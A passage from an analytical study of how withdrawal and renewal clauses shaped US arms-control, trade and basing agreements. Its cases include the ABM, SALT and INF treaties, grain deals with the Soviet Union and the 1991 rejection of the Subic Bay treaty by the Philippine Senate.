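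### Were Russia's new weapons a delayed price?

Withdrawal therefore did the United States little immediate harm, and the argument since then has been about its long-term effects. In 2002 Spurgeon Keeny, a former deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, expected Russia to reduce its forces more slowly until it saw what the Americans would deploy. The Arms Control Association's early assessment, *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty*, identified no country that had begun or expanded a build-up in response, but warned that such effects might take time to appear.

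In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a heavy missile called Sarmat, a gliding warhead called Avangard and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. The designs fit this explanation, because a warhead that manoeuvres and a cruise missile that can take almost any route are both ways around a missile defence.

There are good reasons to doubt that the withdrawal caused these programmes. Putin had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. Soviet engineers had worked on gliding warheads in the 1980s, while the ABM Treaty was in force, and Russia had to replace its ageing Soviet missiles whatever the United States did. At the end of 2017 the American system had 44 interceptors, fewer than the 100 the treaty would have allowed at a single site, and Russia's existing missiles could easily have overwhelmed them. The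 withdrawal probably helped Russian weapons designers win funding, but nobody knows whether they would have won it anyway.

Even if Putin's account is entirely right, it gives little support to the claim that extension rules matter. Russia was worried about American defences that no treaty limited any longer. It would have had the same worry if the ABM Treaty had run for thirty years and the United States had let it lapse in 2002. An extension rule depends on the gap between W and L, and a cost of this kind does not widen that gap because it is part of both.

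The consequences that depend on how a state leaves, such as blame and the other party's anger, were slight here. The gap between W and L must therefore have been narrow, and the Bush administration valued its freedom so highly that it would almost certainly have left under any extension rule. The United States was also lucky that Russia was weak in 2002 and wanted better relations with the West. A stronger or angrier Russia could have responded to the same legal act in ways that harmed the United States much more.

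### The INF and Open Skies treaties

The United States later left two more arms treaties of unlimited duration, again on six months' notice. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, gave notice in February 2019 and left in August. Its NATO allies supported the withdrawal and blamed Russia. About two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States tested a cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

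The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let more than thirty states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States again complained of Russian violations, gave notice in May 2020 and left in November. This time several European allies publicly regretted the decision, and they stayed in the treaty. Russia left in December 2021, after it failed to get guarantees that the remaining members would not pass their data to Washington. Much of the harm thus fell on America's allies, who lost their flights over Russia. As a candidate, Biden had criticised the US exit, but his administration decided not to rejoin.

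An accusation of cheating seems to lower W, at least when allies believe it. The United States had no such accusation to justify leaving the ABM Treaty, and it still faced few consequences.

### Evidence from hundreds of exits

Three American cases are too few to show how much a state normally loses by withdrawing from a treaty. Schmidt's statistical study of damaged relations covers many more exits, but none of these three. It stops in 2010 and leaves out bilateral treaties, because the records seldom make clear which side ended them. The data contain 572 unilateral exits, against 74,255 ratifications, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications.

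For each of the 222 first exits, Schmidt counted how often other states ratified agreements to which the leaver already belonged, then compared members of the abandoned treaty with non-members that had cooperated with the leaver to a similar degree over the previous four years. The members' ratifications fell relative to those of the non-members by 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and 9.8 per cent after four years. The average fall was the 7.9 per cent given earlier, which for a typical treaty with 25 members means about 339 ratifications over seven years instead of 368.

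Schmidt tested whether the members were already drifting away from the leaver, which would make the exit only a symptom. Treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier, Schmidt found no significant decline before the real date. The effect was also similar whether or not the leaver had since changed its leaders, so a new government seems to inherit most of the damage.

These results apply only loosely to arms treaties, since just nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The outcome is also an odd basis for judging a decision about missile defence. A president who believes that interceptors will protect American cities is unlikely to be deterred by the prospect that a few partners may stay out of a future convention on customs or copyright.

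Research on international organisations has similar findings. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. About half of the states that left later returned. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) finds that withdrawal is associated with worse ratings of political risk and lower investor confidence. Other states also become less likely to sign treaties with the state that left or to elect it to the UN Security Council. The material losses from leaving economic organisations were limited on average.

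### Do powerful states pay less?

Schmidt's figures suggest that treaty partners reacted more strongly when the state that left was a major power, probably because such exits attract more attention. Other members are also more likely to follow a powerful state out, which can destroy the benefits it hoped to keep after leaving. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left within five years.

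But a powerful state can bear a stronger reaction more easily, and some penalties don't apply to it. The United States, for example, has a permanent seat on the Security Council, so it never has to win an election to it. It can also gain from threatening to leave. In 2018 it announced that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It then negotiated lower costs for itself and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended.

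Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that states in relative decline are more likely to withdraw, because their bargaining position will only get worse, while rising states have reason to wait. This is in tension with Meyer's argument that rising states are the ones that want exit to be easy. Both can be true if rising states value the right to leave mainly as a threat for later. If the finding carries over to arms treaties, a leading state may be most tempted to leave when it sees a rival catching up.

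### The states that stayed

All these estimates come from states that chose to leave, and a state that expects large losses from leaving will usually stay. Suppose four states would each gain 40 from leaving a treaty, but would also lose 10, 30, 60 and 90 respectively. Only the first two leave. Even a perfect measurement of their losses would give an average of 20, while the average for all four states is 47.5. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give this kind of selection as one reason the material losses they observe are small.

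They also report that governments do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to withdraw. Some of those governments may have decided that leaving would hurt them too much. Others got what they wanted, and some were never serious, so the figure does not measure how often a high W keeps a state in a treaty.

Schmidt's comparison with non-members does not solve the problem either. It can show what the states that left lost by withdrawing, but not what the others would have lost. The data also omit states that stopped complying without giving notice, and include exits from treaties that hardly anyone cared about. Both features probably make withdrawal look less damaging than it would be for a state hesitating over an important treaty.

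The Reagan administration stayed in the ABM Treaty in the 1980s, although it wanted to develop defences in space that the treaty did not even allow it to test. In 1985 it proposed a looser reading of the text instead of giving notice of withdrawal. The Soviet Union could still have answered a withdrawal with thousands of additional warheads, and many in Congress were attached to the treaty. The administration may have expected a much higher W than Bush faced in 2001. It may also have seen little reason to accept any W for the freedom to deploy weapons that did not yet work.

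## US–Soviet renewals, 1977 to 1986: how much leverage the stronger side had

The ABM Treaty had no end date, so the United States could leave it only by withdrawing. Many other US–Soviet agreements had five-year terms, and several expired between 1977 and 1983. Most of them could continue only if both governments agreed. Each expiry gave the United States a chance to ask for concessions on missiles, Poland or trade in return for renewal, without withdrawing or accusing the Soviet Union of a breach.

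How much the United States could get in return for renewing an agreement depended on what Moscow stood to lose. Suppose the United States values freedom from an agreement at 6 and its losses from letting the agreement lapse at 5. Washington gains 1 from a lapse, so Moscow should believe a threat not to renew. If Moscow would lose 8 from a lapse, it should concede anything up to 8 to prevent one. If Moscow can replace most of what it would lose by dealing with other countries, its loss might be only 2, and Washington can get no more than that. If Washington values freedom from the agreement at only 3, it would hurt itself by carrying out the threat, and a well-informed Soviet government would offer nothing.

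### The SALT I Interim Agreement

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972, the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Article VIII of the Interim Agreement set a term of five years "unless replaced earlier" by a fuller agreement (copy held by The Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The Interim Agreement had no extension rule, and either party could withdraw on six months' notice under a supreme-interests clause.

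The agreement entered into force on 3 October 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so its term ended on 3 October 1977. From early April 1977 the withdrawal clause was useless, because a state that gave notice would still have been bound until the agreement expired.

The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Koplow (1989), in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, explains that negotiators chose launchers because they were easier to count by satellite than missiles. The Soviet Union had 1,618 launchers on land, built or under construction, against 1,054 for the United States. Each side could add submarine tubes if it scrapped older launchers, up to a total of 950 tubes for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States.

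The United States led in missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, which the agreement did not limit. Its lead was about five years, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. The American briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) estimated that these missiles would raise the number of warheads on the main land-based force from about 1,100 to 2,100. According to the notes, the United States also had no plans to build more land-based launchers. Washington therefore gave up little under the freeze, which stopped a Soviet build-up if Moscow meant to continue one, though the notes left that intention uncertain.

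In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed at Vladivostok that a successor agreement would run from October 1977, when the existing one expired, to the end of 1985, leaving no gap between them. They hoped to finish it in 1975, according to Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*, but by the summer of 1977 the negotiators were still far apart.

President Jimmy Carter's advisers discussed the coming expiry that July. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance preferred not to ask Congress or Moscow for an extension yet. Vance had already said publicly that the United States could extend the agreement or let it lapse, and that a good successor mattered more. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, worried that Moscow would build up pressure as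 the date approached. His deputy, David Aaron, warned that the Soviets might reject an extension. These officials saw the expiry date mainly as a problem for themselves, and the summary records no suggestion that the United States should demand anything in return for renewal.

Much of that trouble was domestic. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in 1972, it urged the president to accept no future treaty that left the United States with fewer intercontinental weapons than the Soviet Union. A request to extend the unequal limits would probably have reopened that argument during the talks. It was also unclear whether an extension needed a vote, which was one of the questions the Congressional Research Service's *Implications of Extending the SALT I Interim Agreement* (1977) examined.

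In August Carter approved a way around it. Each side would declare separately that it would do nothing inconsistent with the Interim Agreement while the talks continued and the other side showed the same restraint, according to *Memorandum From President Carter to Vice President Mondale, Secretary of State Vance*. Both governments had set a precedent in 1972, when they began to observe the limits before Congress approved them. The Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* found nothing unlawful in the president's ordering American agencies to comply.

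Vance issued the American statement on 23 September 1977. Washington asked only for reciprocity, and Moscow issued a matching statement within days. The treaty lapsed on 3 October, but its limits stayed in place. The legal change was large, because either government could now drop the limits overnight without giving notice or declaring its supreme interests in jeopardy, though neither did.

### An earlier threat, and the concessions of September 1977

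The United States had once tried to use the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause to make the five-year term a deadline for negotiating another treaty, with fuller limits on offensive weapons. On 9 May 1972 its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, declared that American supreme interests could be in jeopardy if the two sides failed to agree on those limits within five years. If that happened, he said, it "would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty".

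The five years passed without a new agreement, and the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. Vance wanted a joint statement with Moscow reaffirming the treaty. Brzezinski, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, questioned whether that was prudent while the new agreement was uncertain, but Carter wrote "ok" in the margin. The threat to withdraw had lost any force it might have had, because the United States no longer had a missile defence site and was not about to build the defences that withdrawal would have allowed.

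Moscow made concessions just before the Interim Agreement expired, which might suggest that the deadline helped. On 22 September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered to limit land-based missiles with multiple warheads to 820, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day. Washington had asked for 800. Gromyko also gave assurances that the Soviet Union would not turn the medium-range bomber the Americans called Backfire into an intercontinental one.

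Five days later Gromyko went further. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* with Carter describes his offer to cut the overall ceiling on missiles and bombers from 2,400 to 2,250. Gromyko also agreed to count every launcher at two disputed sites in Ukraine as holding multiple-warhead missiles, a decision that had been "quite painful".

The timing suggests that the deadline did not cause these results. By 27 September the United States had already promised to keep to the old limits, so it had given up any threat to let them lapse. Gromyko attributed the concession on the Ukrainian sites to the importance Carter attached to them. The Americans had also made concessions. They dropped their demand that no more than 190 of the largest Soviet missiles carry multiple warheads, and they agreed to count bombers armed with cruise missiles under the ceiling for multiple-warhead weapons.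 Ordinary bargaining over the successor agreement explains these results well enough.

Washington used its lead in long-range cruise missiles to bargain over how long limits on them would last. Moscow wanted the limits in the main treaty, which was to run until 1985. Carter wanted a 2,500-kilometre range limit on air-launched cruise missiles to appear only in a three-year protocol, and Gromyko accepted this on 27 September. Limits on cruise missiles launched from land and sea also went into the protocol.

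Brzezinski had already told Carter that a cap on bombers with cruise missiles would have no significant effect if it lasted only as long as the protocol, because the United States would have almost no such bombers by then. A leading state gives up little by accepting a limit that expires before its new weapons are ready. It needs neither a withdrawal right nor a fight over renewal, because the limit ends automatically.

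### SALT II, a treaty that never entered into force

Carter and Brezhnev signed the successor, SALT II, on 18 June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and at most 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with cruise missiles. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Carter and then Ronald Reagan nevertheless promised to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev said much the same, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

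SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 if it had ever been in force. Both sides kept observing its limits after that date. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be guided by them, and in late November it exceeded one by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

The value to the United States of being free of the limits (B) had changed. In 1977 it had few weapons that the old limits kept it from deploying. By the mid-1980s new submarines, missiles and cruise missile bombers were entering service, and the United States would have to retire older weapons to stay within the limits. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, from a conservative think tank that opposed unconditional compliance, estimated that the United States would have to dismantle between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads by 1991. The Soviet Union would have to dismantle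 about 558 missiles, only 112 of them with multiple warheads. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the comparison counts warheads for the United States but missiles for the Soviet Union, and one large Soviet missile could carry as many as ten warheads. The comparison still shows why B was rising.

No clause required Reagan to give a reason for not renewing, but the United States gave one anyway, accusing the Soviet Union for years of breaking its arms control commitments. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, issued after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, stated that Moscow had still not corrected its violations. It also cited a UN resolution urging compliance, which had passed by 131 votes to none with 16 abstentions. A government with allies and voters to persuade will often allege a breach if it can, even though the law lets it decline to renew without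 doing so. Letting a treaty lapse may therefore differ less from withdrawal politically than it does legally.

If the United States abandoned SALT II to make Moscow correct the alleged violations, the move had failed by the end of 1986. But it did the United States little visible harm. Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik less than five months after the announcement, and they signed the INF Treaty in December 1987.

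### Science, energy and space after martial law in Poland

On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting members of Solidarity, the independent trade union. Reagan blamed Moscow and announced seven measures against it on 29 December (Reagan Library, 1981). Among other things, the United States suspended flights by the Soviet airline Aeroflot and stopped licensing exports of computers and other advanced equipment. It would not renew exchange agreements that were about to expire, including those on energy and on science and technology, and would review the rest. The space cooperation agreement, which Reagan did not name, lapsed in May 1982.

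Reagan also suspended talks on a new maritime agreement. The existing one expired two days later, and the United States then imposed new controls on Soviet ships entering its ports.

The United States led in most civil technology, though Soviet scientists were strong in some fields, such as fusion research and long space flights. Moscow probably had more to gain from the exchanges than Washington. Reagan wanted the Soviet Union to permit the restoration of human rights in Poland, a demand unrelated to energy research or spacecraft. He declined to renew the exchange agreements, which he could do without claiming that Moscow had broken them or that they endangered American interests.

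The United States gave up little by letting the exchange agreements expire in protest, but this put little pressure on the Soviet Union, because no Soviet leader was likely to risk losing control of Poland to save a programme of scientific visits. In June 1982 Reagan extended the sanctions on oil and gas equipment and conceded in another statement (Reagan Library, 1982) that "little has changed" in Poland. The Polish government lifted martial law in 1983 and freed thousands of political prisoners, and Reagan ended the trade sanctions on Poland in 1987, as Scally reported in *President Reagan lifts trading sanctions*. The sanctions may have contributed to the changes in Poland, but the expired exchange agreements were a small part of a large package, and nobody can separate their effect from the rest.

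Reagan may not have expected much more. When asked on 29 December what the sanctions would achieve, he said they were meant to "convey to those regimes how strongly we feel" (Reagan Library, 1981). If so, part of B was the satisfaction of being seen to act, which Washington got regardless of what Moscow did.

Which agreements Washington could use as leverage depended on their renewal terms and dates. The 1972 US–Soviet environmental agreement renewed automatically every five years unless one side objected at least six months beforehand. The next deadline for objecting fell in late November 1981, about three weeks before martial law was declared in Poland. When Reagan then looked for agreements to end, he could easily drop those that needed a new signature, but it was too late to stop this one from running until 1987.

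The extension rule clearly made a legal difference here, but a modest one. American officials could still hold fewer meetings and start fewer projects under the environmental agreement, and they may not have wanted to end it. The case resembles the missed deadlines in the model because the automatic extension kept in the agreement a government that had no reason to object in time.

A refusal to renew is also hard to use twice. Once an agreement has lapsed, a government can no longer threaten to end it and can only offer to restore it, which the other side may have learned to do without. Washington and Moscow signed a new space agreement in April 1987. In the five years since the old one lapsed, it had given Washington no further influence over events in Poland.

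### Grain

The United States seemed to hold the stronger position because it was the world's largest grain exporter, and the Soviet Union often could not grow enough to feed its people and livestock. An agreement signed in 1975 required the Soviet Union to buy at least 6 million metric tons of American wheat and corn a year and let it buy 2 million more. The agreement covered five years of trade from October 1976.

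Carter restricted grain sales in January 1980 to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan, but still let it buy the 8 million tons that the grain agreement guaranteed. The agreement therefore preserved some sales that the American government might otherwise have stopped. Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981. Soon afterwards the two sides agreed on another 6 million tons, although it was unclear how much Moscow wanted to buy, according to Time's *A grain deal with the Soviets may benefit both sides*. In August they extended the expiring agreement by a year, to 30 September 1982.

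An official's paper in a file at the Reagan Library suggests that the United States was more eager to sell than the Soviets were to buy. In October 1981 the United States offered another 15 million tons, which raised the total available for the year to 23 million. When the official wrote the paper, some time after the sanctions over Poland, the Soviets had bought 13.9 million. With 9 million tons still unsold, the United States was in a poor position to threaten them with a shortage.

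Martial law in Poland interrupted the administration's planning for a new long-term agreement. On 29 December 1981 Reagan postponed the negotiations until Moscow showed, as he put it the following summer, "with deeds and not just words" that it would allow reconciliation in Poland. By July 1982 the existing agreement had two months left. Reagan again ruled out a long-term agreement while the repression continued, but he authorized talks on another one-year extension (Reagan Library, 1982).

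Reagan extended the agreement because, he said, the embargo had done little serious damage. Other countries had sold Moscow the grain that American farmers could not, and the farmers had borne the cost. The short extension was meant to keep the sales without offering the security of a long-term agreement. It pleased few farmers. The American Farm Bureau Federation saw almost nothing in it for them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US farmers aren't smiling at Soviet grain extension* (1982), and congressional elections were three months away.

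In 1983 the Soviets also used the expiry date as leverage. They told Washington that they wanted a long-term agreement and were not interested in further one-year extensions, according to the CIA's *U.S.-USSR Grains Agreement* (1983), a paper for American officials dated 7 April. The paper's first option was to let the agreement expire without a replacement, which would have fitted Reagan's policy on Poland. Fifteen days later Reagan proposed negotiations on a new long-term agreement to reaffirm American "reliability as a supplier of grain", according to a statement at the Reagan Library (1983). By then Poland had suspended martial law but not lifted it.

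The negotiators reached agreement in Vienna on 28 July (Reagan Library, 1983), after only three rounds. The new agreement ran for five years and raised the minimum Soviet purchase to 9 million tons a year, which gave American farmers a larger guaranteed market. In return, Reagan gave up trying to trade a long-term agreement for changes in Poland.

The United States first used its veto over renewal to hold back a long-term agreement, but it was unwilling to end the trade. Moscow then refused the short extensions, and its threat was more credible than Washington's because it could buy grain elsewhere. The leading exporter therefore had less leverage, at least while grain was plentiful. After a bad harvest in Canada, Argentina or Australia, Moscow would have lost more from a lapse, and the same refusal from Washington might have won some concession.

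### Did the clauses matter at all?

A sceptic could argue that expiry dates matter little. The Interim Agreement was in force for five years. The superpowers then observed negotiated limits for more than eight and a half years without any treaty on offensive weapons in force, until the United States decided that the limits no longer suited it. On this view, interests explain both the restraint and its end, and extension rules and withdrawal rights had little effect on either.

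The sceptic is mostly right about 1977. Both superpowers seem to have had a B below L, so they would have kept to the limits under any of the clauses in the model. The long period of restraint is therefore weak evidence of how the clauses would work on a state that wanted to leave.

The dispute over the Soviet SS-19 missile also supports the sceptic. The Interim Agreement barred new silos for "heavy" missiles but did not define the word. The United States declared in 1972 that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the existing light ones as heavy. The Soviets rejected this definition and deployed the SS-19, which fell between the two classes. Washington eventually acknowledged that this was not a violation. Moscow had accepted other limits but, Koplow explains, refused to define "heavy" in order to protect missiles it was already developing.

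Still, the two short parallel statements of September 1977 probably could not have worked without the expired treaty. Officials did not have to invent new ceilings, because both sides had already negotiated them, along with counting rules and a ban on interfering with each other's satellites. The written limits remained useful after they lost their legal force, which is a reason to draft a treaty carefully but not to expect much from its extension rule.

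Reagan's handling of two sets of limits that his administration disliked is better evidence that the clauses mattered. The ABM Treaty was in force, and Reagan never used its withdrawal clause. The SALT II limits rested on political promises, and he dropped them with an announcement. We would expect this if withdrawing from a treaty is harder than ceasing to observe a political promise. But bombers with cruise missiles were ready to deploy in 1986 and space-based defences were not, so freedom from SALT II was also more useful at the time. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to the clause.

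## US bases in the Philippines, 1991: when the leading state wanted renewal

The United States could usually decide for itself whether to renew an agreement with Moscow, but in 1991 it needed Philippine consent to keep Subic Bay, its largest naval base in Asia. It wanted ten more years, and the Philippine Senate refused. The last American ship left fourteen months later. The Philippines was able to push out a leading state, as the table of extension rules above suggests a weaker party can when both must agree to continue.

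### How a 99-year agreement came up for renewal

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and ruled it until 1946. The Military Bases Agreement of March 1947 let the United States keep 23 installations for 99 years, including Clark Air Base and the naval facilities at Subic Bay, according to Country Studies, a series of reference handbooks. American authorities could also try Filipinos in cases involving American servicemen.

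The two governments agreed in 1959 to cut the term to 25 years and amended the agreement in September 1966. The amendment, *Exchange of Notes Constituting an Agreement Amending Article XXIX of the Agreement* (1966), kept the agreement in force for 25 years from 16 September 1966, after which either government could end it on one year's notice. The governments could agree on a longer fixed period, but if they did nothing, the agreement would continue and the bases could stay open. Later accounts often describe the agreement as expiring in 1991, but the amendment contains no such expiry.

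The need for renewal came from Philippine domestic law. After the dictator Ferdinand Marcos fell in February 1986, President Corazon Aquino appointed a commission to write a new constitution, and some of its members wanted to ban foreign bases altogether. One of them, Adolfo Azcuna, argued in a speech (commission record *R.C.C. No. 84*, 1986) that the country could let the agreement lapse in 1991 without "reneging on any obligation", because it had promised the bases only until then. He was in effect claiming that L is smaller than W. He also misdescribed the agreement, which would not lapse unless one side gave notice.

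The commission settled on a conditional ban in Section 25 of the constitution's transitory provisions, reproduced in Lawphil's *G.R. No. 212426* (2016). It prohibits foreign bases, troops or facilities "after the expiration in 1991" of the bases agreement, except under a new treaty. The Supreme Court of the Philippines said in *Bayan v. Zamora* (2000) that two thirds of the Senate must approve the treaty, the other country must recognise it as a treaty, and voters must ratify it in a referendum if Congress requires one.

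Under the agreement, the bases could therefore stay until a year after one government gave notice, but under the constitution they needed a new treaty by September 1991. A state cannot ordinarily use its own constitution to excuse breaking a treaty, so Manila still had to give notice, and the two governments disagreed about when it could. Aquino indicated in 1988 that American rights might end in September 1991, since some Filipinos thought the year's notice could run before the 25 years were up. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1988) that the Pentagon thought it had until September 1992. In May 1990 Manila acted on its own reading and notified Washington that the agreement would end on 16 September 1991.

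### The price of staying

The Philippines had been raising the price of the bases for years. The United States promised to seek $500 million for five years in 1979 and $900 million for the next five in 1983, then agreed to $962 million for two years in 1988, according to *Political Economy of United States Military Bases*, another of the Country Studies. Unadjusted for inflation, the annual figure rose from $100 million to $180 million to $481 million. The weaker party could evidently get more money at each review without closing any bases.

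Talks on the period after 1991 began in May 1990. By April 1991 Manila was asking for $825 million a year, $400 million of it in cash or grants, for a seven-year extension. Washington offered $360 million a year for ten to twelve years, plus extras such as trade concessions and surplus military equipment. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Wide Differences Remain on Philippine Bases* (1991) said the United States was "not going to pay more for less," since it had already agreed to give up four smaller facilities and remove its combat aircraft.

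In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo erupted and covered nearby Clark Air Base in ash. Repairs would have cost more than $500 million, and the United States gave up the base. Time magazine called the volcano "a kind of mediator", since the negotiators finished quickly once they had only Subic Bay to discuss. On 27 August they signed a treaty for the US Navy to stay there for ten years at $203 million a year, with a larger payment in the first year.

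American planners had been unsure of the outcome for some time. GAO (1992), Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon had planned to defer operational construction projects and go ahead with those that protected its personnel. The Pentagon nevertheless spent about $182 million on buildings and structures in the Philippines between 1989 and 1991. Most of the money went to housing and similar projects, and $114,000 went to two tennis courts at Subic Bay. The United States had $763 million in buildings and structures there that it could not remove, some of them already under the ash at Clark. It would also owe Filipino employees about $71 million when it left. A state that has built on its partner's land has more to lose if the partner declines to renew, and the partner knows this when it sets its price for renewal.

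### The vote and the notice

On 9 September the Senate's foreign relations committee, which included all 23 senators, voted 12 to 11 against the treaty. The next day Aquino led marchers to the Senate to demand approval. *Philippine Senate Prepares to Reject US Treaty*, in The Christian Science Monitor, put the crowd that heard her speak at about 100,000 and the rival protest at about 15,000. On 16 September the Senate rejected the treaty, again by 12 to 11. Its president, Jovito Salonga, said he would vote "203 million times No" if he could, in a speech quoted by Yeo (2012) in *Under a Weak Security Consensus*.

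The vote was less close than it looks. The treaty needed 16 votes and got 11, so its supporters would have had to win over five opponents, and any eight senators could have blocked it. The treaty would also have failed if the Senate had let the date pass without voting.

Aquino tried to undo the result. The next day her government withdrew its May 1990 notice and accepted the American reading of the 1966 amendment, under which the navy had a year to leave after any new notice. She also planned a referendum to overturn the vote, according to *Aquino Acts to Blunt Rejection of Base Treaty* (1991), in the Los Angeles Times. The referendum required three million signatures and would have faced a court challenge. On 3 October she dropped the plan and proposed a three-year withdrawal instead.

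A three-year withdrawal would have kept the navy in the Philippines well past the elections of May 1992. According to *US Base Pullout Puts Philippine Economy at Risk*, in The Christian Science Monitor, this made it more likely that a new Senate would reverse the decision. But the talks broke down on 27 December, chiefly because Manila wanted to take control of the base gradually during the withdrawal and Washington would not say whether its ships carried nuclear weapons, which the Philippine constitution banned. Aquino's government gave one year's notice on 31 December (Ferrer, 2009, *The Dynamic of the Opposition to the US Bases in the Philippines*). When asked about renegotiating with the next government, an American official said the navy would leave at a pace that ruled out "any walking back". The navy's last ship left in November 1992.

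### What the renewal requirement changed

Legally, Subic Bay closed because the Philippines gave notice to terminate the bases agreement, much as the United States later withdrew from the ABM Treaty. President Aquino ended the agreement even though she wanted to keep the base, because the Philippine Senate had already refused a new treaty, and without one the bases had no secure place under the constitution.

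Without Section 25 of the constitution, the bases would have stayed open until one government gave notice, and neither president wanted them closed. Aquino's government did give notice in 1990, but it did so at the start of negotiations with the constitutional deadline ahead, so this is weak evidence of what it would have done without that deadline. Its withdrawal of the notice the day after the Senate vote is much better evidence. The renewal requirement moved the decision from a president who favoured the bases to a Senate in which eight opponents could block renewal.

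The twelve senators who voted no might not have ended the agreement under a different rule. *Building US-Philippine Ties On More Than Military Bases*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that a few of them objected to the compensation. A senator can reject a poor offer in the hope of a better one without wanting to expel the navy. If the Senate had instead needed a simple majority to order a notice of termination, one such senator could have defeated the motion 12 to 11 by voting against it.

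The requirement probably also reduced the diplomatic harm of refusing. A senator who voted no could say, as Azcuna had, that the Philippines was keeping its promise to the last day. When the notice followed in December, both governments stressed that they would remain friends, and their 1951 defence treaty stayed in force. Subic Bay employed 32,000 Filipinos, and the government expected the closure to cut national output by as much as 2 per cent. But the country would have lost those jobs and rents however the bases closed, so those losses count in both L and W.

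### Would the bases have closed anyway?

Washington seems to have needed the bases less by 1991 than it had a decade earlier. In the early 1980s Pentagon studies estimated that replacing Subic Bay would cost about $14 billion, according to a former official interviewed by ADST, which collects the oral histories of American diplomats. By December 1991 an official said that "many, if not most" of the base's activities would simply stop. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and with it the main reason for keeping so many ships in the western Pacific. A week before the Philippine Senate vote, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had announced that the United States was ready to leave. Richard Solomon, who became ambassador in 1992, recalled that the Pentagon was fed up with the Filipinos and reluctant to pay the rent.

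Some of this was surely bravado. Governments about to lose a vote often say they do not mind, and the same administration had spent 15 months negotiating to stay. The Cato Institute, a think tank that wanted the bases closed, complained in 1991 that it had taken "an act of God" to get American forces out of Clark. *Barracks and barricades* (Brown and Dulay 2020) also rejects the idea that the United States had merely lost interest. But the United States was no longer willing to pay as much. A few senators objected to the money, so a US government that still feared the Soviet navy might have offered more and won some of the five votes it lacked, though it is doubtful that it could have won all five.

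Nationalist opposition was strong, but its strength among the public is hard to measure. Brown and Dulay report that by March 1990 fewer than 30 per cent of Filipinos supported keeping the bases past 1991. *The vindication of Jovito Salonga*, a column in the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer, recalls confidential polls in which opinion was on balance favourable, and the Los Angeles Times described polls before the referendum plan in the same way. Differently worded questions may explain some of the difference. After the Senate rejected the treaty, its approval rating rose by more than 35 points. In *The Historic Senate Vote of 16 September 1991*, Simbulan (2018), who worked in the Senate at the time, credits the rejection to a broad movement against bases and nuclear weapons that pursued its aim step by step.

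Brown and Dulay argue that Philippine politicians tolerated the bases when they feared overthrow from within the country and turned against them when they felt safe. By 1990 the communist insurgency had half its peak strength, so senators felt safe enough to vote for sovereignty. But Aquino feared her own army. American jets had flown over rebel camps during a coup attempt in December 1989, and she wanted that protection to continue.

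If this is right, the date mattered a good deal. The negotiators chose September 1991 back in 1966, and it happened to fall after the insurgency had weakened and four weeks after the failed coup in Moscow. At the height of the insurgency in the mid-1980s, the same requirement might well have led to a renewal.

Clark would have closed under any rule because of the volcano. Subic Bay would probably have closed too, but later. Aquino herself defended the treaty as providing ten years to prepare for the "sure end" of foreign bases. The renewal requirement therefore seems to have shortened US use of Subic Bay by most of a decade, through a vote in which the United States had no say.

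### The American return

Military cooperation shrank after 1992, and the two countries suspended their regular exercises. Solomon thought China pressed its claims in the South China Sea partly to show that the Americans had gone. In February 1998 Manila and Washington signed the Visiting Forces Agreement, which governs American troops who come for exercises and gives them no bases. The Philippine Senate approved it in May 1999 by 18 to 5, according to *What Went Before*, an Inquirer chronology. Joseph Estrada, the president who ratified it, was a former film star and senator who had done as much as anyone to rouse the public against the bases.

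The Visiting Forces Agreement of 1998 passed under the same Section 25 that had stopped the 1991 treaty. The Enhanced Defense Cooperation Agreement of 2014, which lets American forces use sites inside Philippine bases, never went to the Senate for approval. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that it merely carried out the 1998 agreement. The vote was 10–4–1, according to a statement from the Senate of the Philippines, which also records Senator Miriam Defensor Santiago's objection that both agreements fell under Section 25. American forces returned without permanent bases. Section 25 had once let eight senators block them, but it no longer gave the Senate a vote on where they could operate.

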